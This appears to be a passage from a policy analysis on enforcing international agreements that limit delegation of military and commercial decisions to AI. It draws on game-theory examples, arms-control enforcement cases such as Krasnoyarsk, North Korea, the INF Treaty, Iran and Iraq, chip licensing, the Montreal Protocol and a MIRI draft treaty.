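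But a network on standby also makes cheating easier. A state that can respond within an hour can also break its promise within an hour, perhaps just before an attack. The other side then has only until the first clash to respond, and even a response within hours may come too late. There may be much more time to respond in the case of a bank or a welfare office, because no single day decides the outcome.

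A rival could match a gradual violation. If two states each had 60 missile batteries and one automated three, the other could automate three of its own, and officers would still control 57 on each side. A threat to respond this way is easier to believe than a threat to end the whole agreement over three batteries. But it would not stop a state that wanted both sides to automate, because that state could end the agreement three batteries at a time.

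A response may also fail to undo what the violator has gained. Suppose a bank lets software decide its loans, cuts its prices and wins a fifth of a competitor's customers. When the competitor delegates too, many of those customers will stay with the first bank. In the original game, a cheat that keeps a gain of h after the response gets 1.0 + h instead of 1.0, so the probability of detection must be at least 0.7 / (2.2 − h) to deter cheating. That is 41% if h is 0.5, 58% if it is 1.0, and 100% if it is 1.5. If the lasting gain is any larger, reciprocity can't deter cheating even when detection is certain.

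Lost skills make it harder to repair the agreement. Officers who no longer judge approaching aircraft will probably get worse at it, and some will leave. After a year of open competition, the two governments might want to restore human control but no longer have enough people who can exercise it. A penalty meant to last one year could then become permanent. A permanent penalty deters more strongly, but fear of causing one might also make the injured government reluctant to respond.

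Automating in response may also be dangerous. In the original game, the injured state gains 0.4 by automating too. But two automated networks might react to each other faster than any officer could intervene. If the added risk of war lowered each state's payoff by more than 0.4, the injured state would be better off leaving its officers in place. The violator could foresee this and expect to keep its payoff of 3.2.

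Even when a return to open competition works as a penalty, it adds to the harm the agreement was meant to prevent, because both states end up with automated networks after one violation. If the injured state had kept its promise, it would have been weaker, but people would still control one side's weapons. This objection does not apply if the threat alone prevents violations, so it matters most when deterrence is unreliable. A tariff or a fine might hurt the violator just as much without increasing delegation to AI.

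Threatening to delegate in return can deter a violator only if it cares whether the other side delegates. A government that lets software assess welfare claims loses little if a foreign government does the same. The threat makes sense for weapons, and perhaps for firms that compete for the same customers, but not for most of what a state does at home.

### Withdrawal when many have signed

If one party responds to a violation by delegating to AI too, the violator is the only other member harmed in a two-party agreement, but in a ten-party agreement the response also harms members who kept their promise.

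Suppose ten states promise not to automate their air defences. A state that automates gains 1, and each of the other nine loses 0.25. If one state cheats and another automates in response, the cheat loses only 0.25 of its gain, and each of the eight states that kept their promise loses another 0.25. Four states must respond to cancel the cheat's gain. The cheat and the four responders then break even, because each gains 1 from automating and loses 1 to the other four. The five states that kept their promise lose 1.25 each.

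Those five also have a reason to give up, because a state that automates at this point loses 0.25 instead of 1.25. If all five automate, all ten states will have automated networks and each will lose 1.25. The threat of this collapse might deter the first state from cheating, but only if that state believes the others would respond by automating.

Delegation is harder to aim at a violator than a tariff, which can apply to the violator's goods alone. A state might be able to automate only the batteries that face the violator's border, but a bank that lets software make its decisions competes with every other bank, including those that still pay human reviewers. A large agreement could therefore benefit from replacing general withdrawal with a response that affects only the violator.

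### Chips that carry out the response

One possible answer is to build the response into the AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Onni Aarne and James Petrie) considers adding to each chip a secure processor that could prove what the chip had been used for, or refuse certain uses. Some agreements would use these processors only for verification and leave the response to governments. Others would have the chips enforce a set of rules that no state could change alone.

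The idea most relevant to reciprocity is an operating licence that AI chips must renew regularly. If a state broke its promise, the other side could refuse to renew the licence, and the chips would stop working. In the simplest form of a mutual veto, each bloc of states could disable much of the other's AI computing. The injured state could respond without delegating anything to AI, so a successful response would reduce delegation instead of spreading it. The response could also deny the violator the benefit of cheating without affecting members that complied.

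A built-in response may also be more credible. O'Neill points out that an inspecting government may benefit from committing in advance to a response it would later prefer not to carry out, but that the threat is credible only if some mechanism forces the government to follow through. A chip that stops working when its licence expires could provide part of that mechanism. But if a government still has to decide whether to withhold the licence, it can back down, just as it can with sanctions.

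How quickly licensing could stop a cheater would depend on how long each licence lasts. A state that received a three-month licence the day before it cheated could use its chips for nearly three more months. That might be quick enough for a pause in AI development, but it would be far too slow for air defence. Very short licences would reduce the delay, but they would also make a country's defences depend on continual permission from a rival. No government is likely to accept that for weapons it might need against that rival.

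Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might one day use such chips to prove that their drones keep a human in the loop, though they call the use of these devices in military systems quite speculative. One problem they leave open is how to stop a state from swapping in an unrestricted chip when a war starts. The small scale of delegation adds to the difficulty, because compromising a few chips may be enough to run a model in a forbidden way, whereas training a forbidden model requires compromising many.

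A chip also can't detect whether an officer has thought about a decision. It could block firing until somebody pressed a button or sixty seconds passed, and either rule would make a two-second approval impossible. But an officer could still wait out the minute and approve everything.

Fixed rules also make a sudden collapse less likely, because a state that wanted to leave would normally have to start making unrestricted chips, which would give others time to react. But if a state secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips, its rivals would still be bound by them. Aarne and Petrie therefore think agreements based on verification would probably be more stable, since each side can drop its own restraint as soon as it detects a violation by the other.

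Their calculation in the second section shows why speed matters. A rapid response keeps the first cheater's chance of winning the race near 50%, and cheating becomes worthwhile only at about 74%. But if winning is worth twice as much as the balance of power, that threshold falls to 56%, so even a short delay could make cheating worthwhile.

Built-in responses therefore look more promising for large commercial data centres than for weapons. They could help where retaliation is slow or where governments are reluctant to retaliate because it would harm them too. But states would have to install the chips before anyone cheated, and trust that nobody would use a veto to win concessions on other issues.

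### What to measure

Military exercises could estimate the two lengths of time that matter most, the response window and the response time. To measure the window, organisers could automate one team's air defences without warning and let the other team follow after an hour, a week or six months. The window would be the longest delay after which the second team could still restore the balance. To measure the response time, a government could run unannounced drills that begin with a truthful report of a violation and end with a working automated network. The drills should include the ministers who would have to give the order, because their hesitation might take longer than the technical work.

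Researchers could also test how much of its gain a violator keeps after others respond. An air force could take some officers off interception decisions for three, six or twelve months, then use the same recorded flights to compare them with colleagues who had kept making those decisions. It should also measure how long retraining takes. In commerce, researchers could follow firms that delegated early and count how many of the customers they gained were still with them two years after their competitors had delegated too. The exercises should also compare the number of accidental clashes with one automated network and with two, which would show whether retaliation is too dangerous to be credible.

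How much each government values restraint is much harder to measure. Officials have reasons to exaggerate it in negotiations, and a new leader could suddenly change it. The amount a government agrees to pay for inspections would be a rough guide, because a government that values an agreement highly should be willing to pay more. Even a rough guide would be useful, because this value can change the shortest workable window far more than any plausible error in timing a drill.

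## Do governments punish violations they have established?

The threat of reciprocity deters violations only if the injured government would carry it out. Governments have faced that choice many times in arms control and have often done little. Accurate detection would solve most of this problem if they held back because they doubted the facts, but it would help much less if they knew enough and were unwilling to accept the consequences of responding.

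The two explanations predict different timing. Governments that doubted there was a violation should act soon after the facts become clear, while those reluctant to punish should keep waiting or start to argue that the breach hardly matters. Five cases allow a rough test, though none involves delegation to AI.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Soviet leadership reportedly decided to build the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1979. Nobody could hide a building 150 metres long from satellites, and Russian commentators cited in Koch and colleagues' history of the case say that Moscow expected the United States to find it quickly. By their account, the legal site at Norilsk stood on permafrost, where construction would have been difficult and expensive. Near-certain detection did not deter Moscow from choosing the illegal site, because it expected Washington to dismiss the breach as a technicality.

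American intelligence found the Soviet radar in July 1983. In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that it "almost certainly" violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and in February 1985 he dropped the qualification. His main response came in May 1986, when he announced that the United States would stop observing the limits of SALT II, an unratified treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. He also sped up work on a cruise missile and continued programmes he already wanted. These measures responded to Soviet violations in general, and none was aimed at the radar. He also promised not to deploy more missile warheads than the Soviet Union. In March 1987 he called compliance an essential condition for new agreements, but he signed one nine months later.

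The United States was much firmer in its diplomacy. The Soviet Union offered to stop work on the radar if the United States did the same at its radars in Greenland and Britain. It then offered to remove the equipment if both sides promised not to leave the treaty, and finally to turn the site into an international space centre. The United States refused each time. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev gave up the radar without conditions, and the Soviet Union lost what it had spent on it. Koch and colleagues mostly credit American persistence, but add that Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West and more control over his own military.

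Better evidence might not have made this happen sooner. American agencies agreed from the start that the radar broke the treaty, and disagreed only about how dangerous it was. Some officials thought it could direct a nationwide missile defence, while three congressmen who visited in 1987 thought it was suited only to early warning. A truthful witness could have settled the question, but if the answer had favoured the congressmen, Washington might have pressed less hard.

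### North Korea after the finding of 1993

Inspectors had caught North Korea in a false declaration by April 1993, and Roberts writes that nobody could dispute the nature or extent of its violations. The Security Council asked North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions, which China had made clear it would not accept. Neither China nor Russia would support a war. The freeze negotiated in 1994 rewarded North Korea with fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors.

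That bargain may still have been the best available. It held for eight years, and the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, credits the threat of sanctions with helping to persuade North Korea to accept it. But when the bargain collapsed and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, the Council again took no action. It imposed its first broad sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test and more than 13 years after the original finding.

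Later resolutions banned most of North Korea's exports. The bans cost the country a great deal, but it kept its weapons. The Council had enough proof of a violation in 1993, but it acted only after North Korea had tested a nuclear device, when a response could no longer prevent the country from acquiring one.

### Russia's banned missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 prohibited American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001. American officials believe that Russia began testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. They raised the issue with Moscow in 2013 and publicly declared a violation in July 2014. Russia denied the violation and later said the missile's range fell just short of 500 kilometres.

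Doubt about the facts mattered more here than in North Korea. The United States kept much of its evidence secret to protect its sources, and did not publicly name the missile until late 2017. Its NATO allies did not fully endorse the finding until December 2018. Truthful detection could have avoided most of that four-year delay.

The United States hesitated to punish Russia for violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The Obama administration had concluded by 2014 that Russia was in violation, but it preferred to keep the treaty and persuade Russia to comply again, partly because European governments did not want to host new American missiles. In 2017 the Trump administration began research on a missile of its own and restricted exports to two Russian companies. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019, five years after its public finding, and tested a ground-launched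 cruise missile 16 days later.

Russia lost the benefit of American restraint, what Iklé called a restorative response. President Vladimir Putin may not have minded much, since he had complained since 2007 that the treaty tied Russia's hands while its neighbours built such missiles. He seems to be the half-hearted signatory for whom a return to open competition is a weak threat.

### Iran and the return of sanctions

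Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme and other countries lifted sanctions. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. From July 2019, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency verified that Iran was exceeding the limits. Britain said that more than 60 agency reports over six years had detailed the escalation, according to *Non-proliferation*, a transcript of a UN Security Council meeting.

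France, Germany and Britain nevertheless waited until 28 August 2025 to start the procedure that restored UN sanctions a month later. They had spent much of that time trying to save the deal. Their position was also awkward because Iran said it was responding to the American withdrawal. A penalty deters only if a party can avoid it by complying, and Iran had lost much of its sanctions relief a year before it broke the limits.

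Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, before the UN sanctions, and began a second round of strikes in February 2026. The attacks did serious damage, but they also deprived the inspectors of most of what they knew. Iran refused them access to the bombed sites after the first round, and after the second they could inspect only the Bushehr power station, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). They can no longer account for 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Verification that relies on truthful AI witnesses could fail in a similar way, because a government under attack may switch the witnesses off.

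On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council for refusing inspection. A similar report in 2006 led to a series of sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the report and joined Iran in condemning it, and the Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The evidence of non-cooperation was at least as clear as in 2006, but relations between the Council's permanent members had changed.

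### Iraq, punished for weapons it did not have

Iraq had broken its promises. Friend (2003) recounts in *After Non-Detection, What?* that UN inspectors destroyed more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tons of chemical agents there after the 1991 Gulf War. The Security Council backed the inspectors for several years. Roberts explains that some permanent members then became more interested in buying Iraqi oil, and that by early 1998 Iraq had divided the Council enough to rule out military action. The inspectors left that December.

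UN weapons inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stocks of banned weapons, but their chairman, Hans Blix, was not convinced that Iraq had disclosed everything. Less than four months later, the United States and Britain invaded and overthrew Saddam Hussein, who was later executed. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991.

Friend, a former Pentagon official, points out that critics of arms control had feared inspectors would miss cheating, but in Iraq intelligence services reported weapons that did not exist. Saddam may have encouraged the mistake by staying ambiguous about whether he had them, to look stronger than he was.

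Accurate detection would have been extremely valuable in this case because it might have prevented a war. Mistaken punishment also weakens deterrence, since a government that expects punishment either way has less reason to comply. In the original air-defence game, suppose that a rival wrongly accuses an honest state with probability f and returns to open competition. Honesty is then worth 2.5 − 1.5f, and the chance of catching a real cheat must be at least (0.7 + 1.5f) / 2.2 to deter cheating. If one honest state in five is falsely accused, this threshold rises from 32% to 45%.

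### Sorting the cases

| Case | Were the facts settled? | Violator | Response | What the violator lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk | Breach yes, purpose no | Strong | Late: six years from discovery to surrender | The radar |
| North Korea | Yes, from 1993 | Weak, but China opposed sanctions | Late: 13 years to broad UN sanctions | Most legal exports, but not its weapons |
| INF Treaty | In Washington by 2014, in NATO by 2018 | Strong | Late: five years to US withdrawal | American restraint |
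| Iran | Yes, from 2019 | Weaker, with support from Russia and China | Late: about six years to force and UN sanctions | Facilities, trade and access to arms |
| Iraq in 2003 | No | Weak and isolated | Prompt: under four months after inspections resumed | Its government |

The only prompt response followed the weakest evidence, which suggests that doubt was not the main obstacle to punishment. Similarly, the Council grew less willing to act against Iraq in the 1990s while inspectors were uncovering more. These five famous cases show that proof was neither necessary nor sufficient for punishment. They can't establish how often governments punish violations in general, and the attacks of September 2001 had made Washington unusually ready for war.

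Roberts adds a reason to distrust governments that say they are uncertain whether a violation occurred. The United States had damaged its credibility with some poor accusations, such as the claim in the 1980s that Soviet allies were using a toxic "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, so other governments had grounds to be sceptical. But he notes that they must also have found it more convenient to argue about American evidence than to agree to penalties. Some of the doubt in the historical record was therefore probably reluctance to act, which accurate reports would reveal but not remove.

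Koch and colleagues asked the same 12 questions about four cases: Krasnoyarsk, Iraq, North Korea, and Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles. They suggest that the decisive factor may be how much each side has at stake. In three of the four cases, the violator generally cared more about cheating than the enforcers cared about stopping it. By 1927 Britain and France were tired of enforcing Versailles. Krasnoyarsk was the only violation of the four that ended peacefully in compliance. There the two sides were about equally determined, and the Americans held out longer.

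As Koch and colleagues acknowledge, all four cases were violations. Like the counts of sanctions, the study therefore misses governments that a threat deterred or quickly turned back. The true record of enforcement is probably somewhat better than these cases suggest.

The delays still weaken deterrence. In the repeated game of the previous section, a response that arrives six years after cheating begins deters only a government that values next year's payoff at 83% or more of this year's. With a 13-year delay, the threshold rises to 92%. Two patient Cold War governments might have met the 83% threshold, but a government that expects AI to settle the rivalry soon would not.

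### Small breaches and protected violators

The size of a breach also affects the response. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board expressed concern but did not report the country to the Security Council. The United States and Russia both missed the April 2012 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons, and the other members of the treaty asked for progress reports instead of imposing a penalty. This managerial approach worked tolerably well, with Russia finishing in 2017 and the United States in 2023, but neither country was trying to keep a military advantage.

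Large breaches more often trigger the procedure a treaty prescribes, unless the violator is a permanent member of the Security Council or is friendly with one. UN-backed investigators found that Syria's government had used chemical weapons. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions, and that November Russia vetoed an extension of the investigation. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base within three days of an attack in April 2017, but it acted alone, against a weak state, and months before the investigators formally assigned blame.

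Roberts's explanation for thin coalitions, that a breach often threatens only the violator's neighbours, covers part of this. He also describes governments with other reasons to stay out. Russia in the 1990s partly defined its role by frustrating American aims, China was committed to non-interference, and Washington took only an occasional interest in the institutions it wanted others to support. In 1992 the Council had declared the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to peace. When India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons six years later, the United States found little or no support for economic penalties. (Neither country had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they had not broken it.)

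If a state automates one missile battery at a time, each violation will look more like South Korea's laboratory work than North Korea's bomb, and other governments will be tempted to respond only by asking for clarification. An agreement could counter this by counting breaches together, for example by treating ten minor violations in a year as a major one, so that governments would not need the political will to punish the tenth battery on its own.

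### Deciding the response in advance

If governments hesitate after a violation, they could try to make the difficult decisions beforehand. Acton (2009), in *Deterring Safeguards Violations*, proposed agreeing in advance on how to interpret a breach. A country that hides nuclear material from inspectors breaks Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires it to accept inspection. It can still deny that it wants a weapon, which Article II forbids it to make. Acton suggested that members agree to assume, in the most serious deliberate cases, that the country had broken Article II as well. This would shorten an argument about intentions that might otherwise last for years, without burdening honest members.

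An agreement on delegation could borrow Acton's idea and presume that software made any decision that an officer approved in under ten seconds or that is missing from the log. Truthful detection would make such rules easy to apply. But somebody would still have to decide which cases were serious and deliberate, and the presumption only determines what a state is accused of, not whether it is punished. Acton identified the main weakness as the difficulty of building a consensus in the Security Council for robust action. A member that wants to protect a friendly state can veto a response to an Article II violation as easily as a response to an Article III violation. The treaty's 2010 review conference did not adopt his presumption.

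The Iran deal's "snapback" procedure went further by deciding the penalty. It worked like this:

1. A country taking part in the deal told the Security Council that it believed another had seriously failed to keep its commitments.
2. The Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted.
3. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, including the one that had complained.
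4. If the Council did not pass the resolution in time, the old sanctions returned.

A Security Council veto can normally shield a violator from penalties. In Iran's case, a veto could instead block a resolution to stop sanctions from returning, so Russia and China could not protect Iran alone. In September 2025 they proposed a resolution to delay the process for at least six months, but it failed, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. The procedure restored sanctions despite a divided Council, as it was designed to do.

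But the procedure had already failed once. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) describes how the United States tried to use it in August 2020. The other parties replied that the United States had given up the right by leaving the deal. The Council's president agreed, and the UN Secretary-General declined to proceed. The attempt failed because of who made the complaint, not because Iran's breaches were in question.

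The procedure also needed a government to start it. Three European governments could have done so at any time from 2019, but they acted only 51 days before the mechanism was due to expire. The deadline may well have forced the decision. This suggests that an expiry date can be useful if enforcers would lose their penalty by waiting, although it also lets a violator wait until the penalty expires.

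Finally, snapback restored the sanctions on paper but could not force governments to apply them. Russia and China call the sanctions void and have contested the committee that should supervise them. Because of this dispute, the Council had not agreed on a chair for the committee by July 2026. In March the United States, as the Council's president that month, took on the chair's functions to get the committee reporting again, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The Council never approved the experts who were to monitor the sanctions, and on 17 September Russia and China vetoed an extension of their mandate. AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep* (2026) notes that a Russian veto had ended similar monitoring of North Korea in 2024.

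Two weeks after the vetoes, the United States was pressing for a new multilateral body to monitor the Iran sanctions, Massoud (2026) reports in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*. Such a body may give it better information, but enforcement is lacking too. According to VOA, the US government's broadcaster, an American ambassador told the Council that Russia had bought missiles from Iran and sent it attack helicopters in breach of the sanctions. If that is right, one of the states responsible for the penalty is helping Iran escape it.

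In a better version for AI, a truthful report, rather than a government's belief, would start the procedure, and a benefit would stop automatically, without other states having to impose a penalty. Two rivals might agree to lower certain tariffs for 90 days at a time, renewable only if the witnesses on both sides reported no major breach. Either government could still ignore the agreement and keep the tariffs low, but, as with the trade certificates described earlier, it would have to deliberately decide to spare the violator.

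### When both rivals are great powers

Most of the responses that eventually hurt North Korea, Iran and Iraq could not be used against the United States or China. Both can veto UN sanctions, and an invasion of one by the other would bring unbearable losses. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification* (2010), written about a future ban on nuclear weapons, concedes that smaller states would be reluctant to sanction a great power that broke it. It argues that even perfect verification would not settle how to deter or defeat a state that chose to break the ban. It also says that nuclear-armed governments are willing to commission studies of verification but resist asking their officials to work on the political problems. Research on AI agreements has so far had much the same bias toward verification.

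Krasnoyarsk and the INF Treaty are therefore the most useful precedents. In both cases, the United States had to respond alone or nearly alone, took years to do so, and imposed little penalty beyond undoing Moscow's gain or ending American restraint. Moscow complied over Krasnoyarsk because it wanted a better relationship with Washington, and let the INF Treaty die when it no longer did. These cases suggest that a great power that breaks a promise about delegation should expect protests and, after some delay, the same behaviour from its rival. That might be enough to deter a state that places a high value on its rival's restraint, but it is a weak penalty for one that expects a decisive advantage within a year or two.

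More encouragingly, Koch and colleagues find that agreements between two parties are generally easier to enforce than those with many, because the injured side can respond without anyone else's permission. When the United States demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar, its allies' lukewarm support had almost no effect on the outcome. The United States and China could also respond to each other's violations without a coalition, provided they had chosen their responses beforehand and were willing to use them.

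Three kinds of evidence would justify more confidence that accurate detection leads governments to act. Government archives might show that leaders who pleaded uncertainty in public were also uncertain in private, in which case better facts would have led them to respond. Researchers could list every formal finding of non-compliance, including obscure ones, and measure whether responses came sooner when the accused admitted the facts. They could also present serving officials with a simulated violation, varying at random whether the proof is 70% or 100% certain and whether responding would harm their country a little or a lot. If certainty changed the officials' decisions more than the level of harm did, the reading of these five cases would be wrong.

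The system of AI incident warnings that Washington proposed to Beijing in September 2026 could provide a small real-world test. If the two governments adopt it and one conceals an incident that the other can prove, the other's response will show whether it is willing to sacrifice anything to enforce even a promise that requires little of either side.

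## Can an agreement hold when some never sign?

Governments that are slow to punish a state for breaking an agreement have even less leverage over one that never signed. A holdout can automate its air defences openly, and an honest AI system that reports this exposes no violation, because the holdout made no promise. The holdout's advantage can still lead members to leave the agreement.

Part of the problem is free-riding. If eight of the ten countries around a sea keep officers in charge of their missiles, the other two face fewer mistaken shots and have faster networks. Each of the eight may wonder why it should keep accepting a slower network to make its neighbours safer.

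Business can also move to countries outside the agreement. Suppose one country requires a person to decide every business loan, and a foreign lender without that rule takes 30% of the market by offering cheaper loans. Inspectors would find every domestic bank complying, but people would decide only 70% as many loans as before.

Finally, members may fear that a holdout will overtake them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty bound the United States and Russia but not China. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told the Senate that more than 90% of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty if China had belonged to it. When President Trump announced in 2018 that he would leave the treaty, he mentioned China's missiles as well as Russia's cheating. Better inspections in Russia could not have resolved the concern about China.

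### Few join when much is at stake

Downs and the Chayeses argued about whether members keep their promises. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, points out that states must first decide whether to make those promises, and that no rule of international law obliges a state to join a treaty. To isolate that decision, he assumes in part of his analysis that every member complies fully. His result therefore shows how much an agreement can achieve when no member cheats.

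The ten states from the discussion of reciprocity can illustrate his theory. A state that automates its air defences gains 1 and harms each of the other nine by h. The members decide together, and they hold back only if that makes them better off as a group. Compared with a world in which all ten have automated, each member of a group of k states gets

(k − 1)h − 1,

because it gives up 1 and escapes the harm from the other members' networks. Each outsider gets kh.

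Let h be 0.3. Four members would get −0.1 each, so they would not keep an agreement. Five get 0.2 each. If one of the five left, the other four would give up the agreement and the state that left would get 0, so nobody leaves. But a sixth state gets 1.5 by staying outside and would get only 0.5 by joining, so membership stops at five. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of harm.

| Harm from one automated network to each other state | States that join | Total gain if all ten joined | Total gain with those that join |
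|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.15 | 8 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 17.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 44.0 | 13.2 |

All ten states join when full restraint is worth 0.8 in total, but only three join when it is worth 44. A member stays only because it expects the others to give up restraint if it leaves. They would do so when restraint is barely worthwhile, because a single departure ruins it. When restraint is very valuable, the remaining members continue without the one that left, so leaving is safe.

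The states in this example either automate or don't. By contrast, in an example from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, ten countries choose how much pollution to cut. Three sign, and the agreement achieves about 12% of what all ten could have gained together. If all ten signed, each would get 20,000 units of benefit, but any one could get 32,600 by leaving. Adding more countries to the example doesn't help, because still only three sign.

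Barrett predicted in 1994 that environmental agreements would either include many countries and require little of them or include few and require a lot. Climate negotiators have confirmed this "with depressing regularity", according to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*. Small groups can do better. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites the North Pacific fur seal treaty, which had only four members, as a success. Under the original 1911 treaty, the countries that owned the breeding islands also gave the others a share of the skins in return for an end to their hunting at sea.

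Barrett argues that the worst a member can do by cheating is to act as though it had left, so a threat strong enough to keep it in the agreement will also deter it from cheating. As Barrett puts it, "Once free-riding has been deterred, compliance enforcement comes free of charge." This is true only if the other members notice the cheating, which truthful detection guarantees. But on this theory, cheating is not the main obstacle to a deep agreement with many members.

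The theory assumes that all states are identical, but two or three may matter more than all the rest. It also applies only to games in which each state alone is always better off delegating. In the assurance game from the second section, a state wants to hold back if enough others do, so it has no reason to free-ride.

### Starting only when enough have joined

Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of states have ratified them. Suppose h is 0.6 and the agreement needs all ten states to ratify it. If one state refuses, the agreement never starts, so that state can no longer benefit from the others' restraint. It gets 4.4 if it joins and 0 if it refuses, so it joins.

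If nine have ratified and the tenth refuses, the nine could amend the clause requiring all ten to ratify and start without the tenth. Each of the nine would then get 3.8, and the tenth would get 5.4, more than it would get as a member. If the tenth expects the others to give in, it will hold out. The clause changes the tenth's choice only if the others would really rather have no agreement than one that leaves the tenth out.

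The clause works better in an assurance game. A government that would gladly keep officers in charge but fears being the only one to do so can sign without risk, because its promise doesn't bind it until the others have signed.

A high threshold also gives every required state a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs 44 named states to ratify it, and holdouts including the United States, China and India have kept it from taking effect. The Montreal Protocol instead required 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals. It could not take effect without most of the big users, but no small country could block it.

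### Why joining the Montreal Protocol paid

The protocol also made it expensive to stay outside. From 1990 its members stopped importing the controlled chemicals from non-members. From 1993 they also stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members and stopped importing products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A factory that moved to a non-member country could therefore no longer sell such refrigerators to members.

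Suppose a country earns $100 million a year from exporting such products, and switching to other chemicals would cost it $20 million a year. If it stays outside the agreement, it loses whatever it earns in member countries. Joining therefore pays once members buy more than 20% of its exports. Each new member raises that share for every country still outside, which gives them a stronger reason to join.

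The members also set up a fund in 1990 to cover the extra costs of developing countries, which had ten more years to phase out the chemicals. If the fund paid $15 million of the $20 million, the threshold would drop from 20% of exports to 5%. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. South Korea also joined in 1992, and observers usually cite its exporters' fear of losing markets as a main reason. By 2009 every country in the UN had joined.

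It is hard to say how much of this success came from the trade restrictions. Industry found substitutes more cheaply than expected, and the United States had calculated that the health benefits would far exceed the costs. If switching had cost the country in the example $120 million, no trade restriction on $100 million of exports could have persuaded it to switch. Barrett notes that delegates wanted to use Montreal as a model for the Kyoto climate talks, but argues that this could work only if the underlying costs and benefits were as favourable. The Kyoto Protocol also had no trade restrictions on non-members.

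The protocol's negotiators also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a controlled solvent. In 1993 the members decided this wasn't feasible. Goods that depend on delegated decisions would raise the same problem at customs.

### When the price of staying out is too low

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated how large a trade penalty a climate agreement would need. In the "climate club" he proposed in 2015, members charge at least an agreed price for carbon dioxide emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his computer model, which divided the world into 15 regions, no club survived without a tariff. With a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2% brought in almost every region. At $50 a ton, the club needed a tariff of about 5%, and at $100, even a 10% tariff could not hold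 a large club together.

These figures probably make the idea look better than it is, because the model leaves out retaliation. But they suggest that the necessary penalty rises steeply with depth. A club against delegation would also have to keep raising its penalty as the software improved.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, restricts members' trade with countries that haven't joined. Members can't supply non-members with the most dangerous chemicals, and since 2000 they also can't trade with them in a second group that has some commercial uses. They may still sell non-members a third group if the buyer certifies that it won't use the chemicals for weapons. The American chemical industry warned that it could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out, and the Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect.

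The Chemical Weapons Convention now has more than 190 members, but trade in industrial chemicals had little influence on governments that wanted the weapons. North Korea and Egypt never joined, Israel signed but didn't ratify, and Syria joined only in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes. Trade limits on countries that delegate too much to AI would probably have a similar result, bringing in the states that want to trade but not the ones whose automated weapons most worry their neighbours.

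### A coalition that controls the chips

Some researchers think an AI agreement could succeed even if a few states never sign. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has drafted a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that a coalition doesn't need every state to join if it denies outsiders the means to build superintelligence.

The argument depends on how few companies can make advanced AI chips. American firms, mainly Nvidia, design most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of them with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Three Korean and American firms dominate the market for the necessary memory. If the United States, China and their close allies stopped selling chips and manufacturing equipment to outsiders, the outsiders could not produce the best hardware, and their existing chips would gradually wear out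 or become obsolete.

An outsider could still rent chips abroad, so members would monitor who uses their data centres. They would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or assist banned research anywhere, because a handful of experts who moved abroad could speed up a foreign programme. Members would also ban imports of AI services from non-members, so that firms with lower safety costs could not undercut theirs. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computers for approved uses, and poorer ones would get help with the costs. Before leaving, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and help dismantle its capacity, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft.

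This plan addresses the holdout problem more completely than most AI proposals do, and it deals separately with relocation, undercutting and the fear of being overtaken. But it needs both the United States and China from the start, and China is already trying to reproduce each step of the supply chain. Monitoring non-members is also most expensive at the beginning, when there are many of them and few members to share the cost.

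MIRI acknowledges these drawbacks and the danger that members might abandon the agreement and race if they doubted they could stop an outsider. It recommends membership at least as wide as that of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has about 190 members. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined that treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. Membership that wide would not be enough if, as MIRI believes, one reckless project could kill everyone. The coalition would have to keep every holdout below the computing power such a project needs, and the draft would let members use force as a last resort.

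### Smaller computers, more holdouts

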